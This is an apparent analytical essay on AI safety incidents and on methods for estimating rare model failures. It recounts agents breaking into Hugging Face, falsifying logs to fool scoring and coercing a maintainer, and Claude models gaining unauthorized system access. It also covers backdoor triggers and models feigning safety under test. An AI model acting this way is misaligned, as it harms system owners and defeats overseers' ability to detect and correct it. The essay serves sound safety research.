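A count of serious incidents would have been zero throughout May and June. The near misses held the useful information, but it did not reach the right people. OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. LTCM's lenders had a similar problem because each saw only its own part of the fund's business.

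Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. For about a week after the break-in, OpenAI's record still looked clean to the company itself.

Other companies had warnings too. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After a volunteer software maintainer rejected its code, an agent in public use had also tried to coerce him by publishing a personal attack on him. Anthropic (2026) called this a real-world warning sign.

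Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. A mistake in an outside company's test setup had left the models connected to the internet. According to thezvi, the models had this unintended connection in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic noticed the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests. At a rate of three in 141,006, someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had a 98 percent chance of finding none of the break-ins.

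### What the break-in should change

The break-in arguably does not belong in the record of released products. The prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for release, the safeguards were off, and OpenAI found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The break-in is therefore only weak evidence that ordinary ChatGPT users are in danger.

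It casts much more doubt on the assumption that a developer would notice a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a developer would spot the signs 95 percent of the time. If the developer sees nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. If the developer would spot the signs only half the time, the chance falls only to 5.3 percent, which is almost ten times as high. After July, a 95 percent detection rate is hard to defend for large groups of agents running tests inside a company, though it may be reasonable for a closely monitored product.

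The break-in also undermines the claim that one model's past behavior is a safe guide to the next model's. OpenAI had trained the research agents during the weeks when earlier agents were using the message board and had internet access. The July agents quickly found a new way to do both. Earlier misbehavior may therefore have helped shape the later models, and a simple count of trials would not account for that.

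People who already shared Christiano's view had less reason to change their minds, because they expected models to cheat for high scores. According to Wiblin's summary, the break-in followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. But the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take full control.

The scale of the Hugging Face attack still surprised Cotra, one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she explains that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately and had assumed they wanted to steal answers. The incident felt to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgment about a distance nobody can measure, but she had read the agents' messages.

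The break-in also provides some evidence for Anthropic's side. The company had argued that a model able to hide for months would be very unlikely to appear without intermediate failures first, and the July break-in was a conspicuous intermediate failure. The agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, and the damage was limited. Cotra accepted that the agents had not tried very hard to hide, but warned that future groups might hide better, so the next warning may be less clear. The agents had already worked on falsifying their own logs to fool the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

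So the disagreement is partly about whether future failures will be visible, and partly about whether people will act on the ones they see. Christiano doubts both. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails". OpenAI's timeline supports him, since the tests continued after staff saw warnings in May and June.

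Better monitoring would make future quiet periods more informative. OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes when its systems detect a problem, and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Such a log would let outsiders count near misses. A company that reported none for a year would have to show that it had been looking for them.

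## Estimating AI failures too rare to have been seen

A log of near misses covers only failures that almost happened while someone was looking. Researchers have also tried to estimate the chance of failures that nobody has seen. Some extrapolate from a model's riskiest answers in testing, much as a risk manager extrapolates from a fund's worst days. Others try to calculate the chance from the model's internals, much as an investor can calculate a put seller's loss from the contracts.

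### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal 999 times may get a dangerous answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the elicitation probability of each test query, the chance that the query produces a given harmful behavior. The highest of these probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even if every answer in the test was safe.

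The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, approximately,

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then put a much larger n into the formula.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. In base 10, −log p is 6 at n = 100 and 4 at n = 1,000, so it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold.

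| Number of queries | −log p | Chance that the worst query produces the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. The total risk can also be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

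Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries designed to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The other 28 percent must therefore have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average.

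That is still better than the alternative, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the most extreme ones. The log-normal method was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given danger level were more accurate, with an average error of a factor of six or seven.

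They also asked whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the model favor the bad action, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

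The forecast depends heavily on luck because it uses so few queries. If the highest probability in the example had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 3,000. Fitting ten points reduces this effect but does not remove it. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while people send commercial models billions of queries a day.

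### Extreme value theory and its blind spot

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution tends toward one of three known shapes. A statistician can therefore estimate the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the shape called Gumbel, partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training. The analogy is a reason to try Gumbel but doesn't prove that it fits.

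Risk managers use the same theory to estimate losses larger than any in their records. Suppose a share index falls more than 2 percent on one day in 50 and more than 4 percent on one day in 400, so doubling the size of the loss makes it eight times rarer. If the pattern continues, the index will fall more than 8 percent about once in 13 years and more than 16 percent about once a century. A normal distribution matched to the 2 percent figure would make an 8 percent fall practically impossible, so fitting the tail gives a better estimate.

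The method fails when the largest loss comes from a different process than the ordinary losses. The peso's fixed rate never moved before the 1976 devaluation, so a tail fitted to its daily changes would have put the probability of any fall at zero. XIV's worst days before 2018 likewise came when the funds' own forced buying was still small. The theorem still holds, but it covers only draws from one distribution, and in both cases the largest loss came from a different one.

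A language model's behavior could have the same kind of break. Suppose that one query in a million contains a phrase that always makes a model misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of including the phrase. The method in the worked example would then give a 1 in 15 chance of misbehavior for the worst of a million queries, when that query would actually cause misbehavior every time.

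Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in the number of queries, not a change in their type, and noted that attackers may adapt to the model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a 2026 post on a rival method, suggests that the regular pattern may reflect how dangerous the dataset's prompts are more than how the model behaves in any one situation. If so, a different dataset would give a different forecast for the same model.

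### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeatedly asking the same question takes tens of thousands of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced that number with importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate for this change.

They first make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing text. The pattern is the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless examples. Then they collect answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by

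(probability that the real model writes this answer) / (probability that the copy writes it).

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely to come from the copy than from the real model. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The estimated rate for the real model is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the real model would most likely have included no harmful ones.

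On five small open models, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The brute-force results also showed how a nearly clean record can hide failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent.

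Small changes of wording also greatly changed the risk. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance for a paraphrase of that request. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor predictor of the risk from the same question in other words.

Angell and colleagues addressed this by forecasting the worst case among queries they had set aside, and the forecasts were accurate. But the test was easier than it sounds, because they randomly split 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests and used 30 percent to make the forecast. Nearly every request in the larger group would have had a paraphrase in the smaller one, whereas real users also ask things that nobody at the company thought of.

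The method requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so outsiders cannot apply it to commercial models whose weights are secret. It also relies on another AI model to judge whether answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues warned that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge misses.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer instead of a best estimate. A model writes one piece of text at a time, so its possible answers form a tree, and the researchers search it for branches likely to end in harm. In a simplified version, suppose the model begins its answer by agreeing to help one time in a million, and all 100 continuations sampled from there are harmful. By the rule of three, we can be 95 percent confident that at least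 97 percent of such continuations are harmful, so the total chance of a harmful answer is at least 0.97 in a million. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful branches.

### Working from the model's internals

A developer has more information about a model than any investor has had about a fund. A full list of positions did not reveal the risk in Lo's second hypothetical fund, because the risk came from trades the fund's rule would make later. A developer has the model's weights, which are the whole rule for how it behaves. If researchers could read the weights well enough, they could calculate the chance of a disaster without waiting for one or even finding an input that causes it.

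The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, set out this goal in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The paper considers an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags its catastrophic suggestions. Developers would normally hire testers to look for inputs that set off the detector, then train the model not to fail on them. If failures are rare enough, the testers won't find any and will learn almost nothing.

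Suppose the detector goes off only if a suggestion is extreme in 20 respects at once, and the researchers find the internal feature behind each one. If the features are independent and each is active on 1 percent of inputs, the chance that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing. But if they always switch on together, the chance is 1 in 100. LTCM's risk model also relied on low correlations, which rose in the 1998 crisis.

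The center argues that rough estimates would be enough to catch a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm and act on it. Suppose it does this once in a trillion test inputs, while an honest model would do the same harmful thing by accident once in 10⁴⁰. Testers who try a million inputs have a one-in-a-million chance of catching the pretender. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a billion would still be enough to distinguish the two models. The argument works only if there is a detector with some chance of recognizing the harmful act, and the center does not yet know how to build one.

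Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the idea into a task with known answers. The task was to estimate how often tiny language models with one, two or four layers (commercial models have dozens) would pick a particular token, a word or part of a word, as the next one, given inputs from eight specified sources. They found the true answers by running about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source through the models. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, so the rarest tokens turned up only about four times in those runs.

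The researchers compared two approaches. Importance sampling here searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Activation extrapolation instead models the activations. In one version, the researchers run 1,000 ordinary inputs and split each set of activations into the part that pushes toward the token and the remainder. They then pair every such part with every remainder, which gives a million combinations. If 20 of these would produce the token, the estimate is 20 in a million, even though none of the 1,000 inputs produced it.

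Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat random sampling. But searching for inputs has a basic limit. Suppose a program misbehaves only when a scrambling function turns its input into a number that starts with 60 zeros in binary. No search could realistically find such an input, yet anyone who understands the program can see that the chance of misbehavior is about 1 in 10¹⁸. The center therefore kept working on methods that do not search.

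Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's comparison made the methods look better than they were, because it adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, which would falsely suggest there was no risk. Activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. One likely reason is that it pairs parts from different inputs, which treats them as independent. A risk manager who combined one month's share returns with another month's bond returns would make the same assumption.

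Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. In a simplified version, it starts with 1,000 simulated sets of activations, keeps the 100 that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them to get back to 1,000, and repeats. If the remaining sets produce the token after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. The simulation requires an assumption about how activations vary. When Parulekar and Liu assumed a normal distribution instead of one with fatter tails, the error score was typically about five times worse.

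The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were weighted relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe would probably prefer overestimates, although people would eventually ignore an estimate that was always too high.

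### From tiny models to useful ones

The Alignment Research Center has since moved to simpler networks and a more precise goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It conjectures that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling on anything sampling can estimate. It expects such an algorithm to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure.

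Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reported the first solid success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a basic neural network without the parts that let language models relate words to each other. The method describes each layer's activations by their average, their spread and how far they depart from a normal distribution, then calculates how the next layer changes these measures. Using as much computing power as about 5,700 random samples, it estimated the probabilities of events 100 times too rare to expect in that many samples (about 1 in 570,000), with an error under 30 percent. For events that rare, an estimate from 5,700 samples is less accurate on average than guessing zero.

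The networks were untrained, though, with random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks will require information about how training shaped them, and they leave that problem open. Depth is also a difficulty, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

The only methods that have been tested on commercial models are those that use just a model's inputs and outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of excessive computing resource use for ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Its procedure generates prompts and moves in stages toward those that cause more severe behavior. But the probability applies to the prompts it generates, not those that people write, so a developer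 could use it to rank models but not to tell how often users would see the behavior. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts similar techniques from statistical physics, and its experiments measure the readability of a small story-writing model's output.

| Work | Models tested | Rarity that the researchers could check | Financial counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Claude models from 2024 | The worst of up to 90,000 queries | Fitting a tail to past losses |
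| Angell and colleagues | Open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 answers | Simulating crashes and weighting each by its real probability |
| Parulekar and Liu | Trained models with one to four layers | 1 in a billion inputs | Working out a loss from positions |
| Wu and colleagues | Untrained networks | About 1 in 50 million inputs | Working out a loss from positions |

The methods that could in principle detect the strangest failures have so far worked only on the simplest networks.

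### A trigger that no test input contains

None of these methods can yet detect a failure whose trigger is missing from the inputs under study. Extrapolation relies on the tail of the test results, and a missing trigger adds nothing to that tail. An unsafe copy only helps estimate how often the model would misbehave on a query that somebody already has.

Perfect knowledge of a model's weights would not be enough by itself to estimate its risk of failure, because every estimate is a probability over some specified set of inputs. Suppose a model will misbehave when it reads news of a particular event next year, and the specified inputs contain no such news. The chance of misbehavior on those inputs is zero, so even a flawless method would give an estimate of zero. A model's ability to recognize tests makes this problem worse, because the model can hold off misbehaving until it sees a sign that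 testers do not know how to fake.

For this case, the center discusses widening the set of inputs, for example by adding random noise, until it has some chance of including the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase of ten tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, completely random text contains it about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. The estimate would no longer be zero, but it would be useless as a forecast of failures in real use. It would help only if researchers could distinguish it from the tiny chance that a safe model fails by accident.

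More ambitiously, the center hopes to use the information stored in the model itself. A model that is set to misbehave when a particular event occurs must store something about that event in its weights, so an estimate that drew on the same information could include it. This is the closest match to reading a put seller's contracts, which state the strike price even if the market has never fallen that far. But nobody can yet reliably extract a trigger from the weights of a large model. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's returning executive director calls its research program an "ambitious bet" and plans to spend the next six months pushing it forward.
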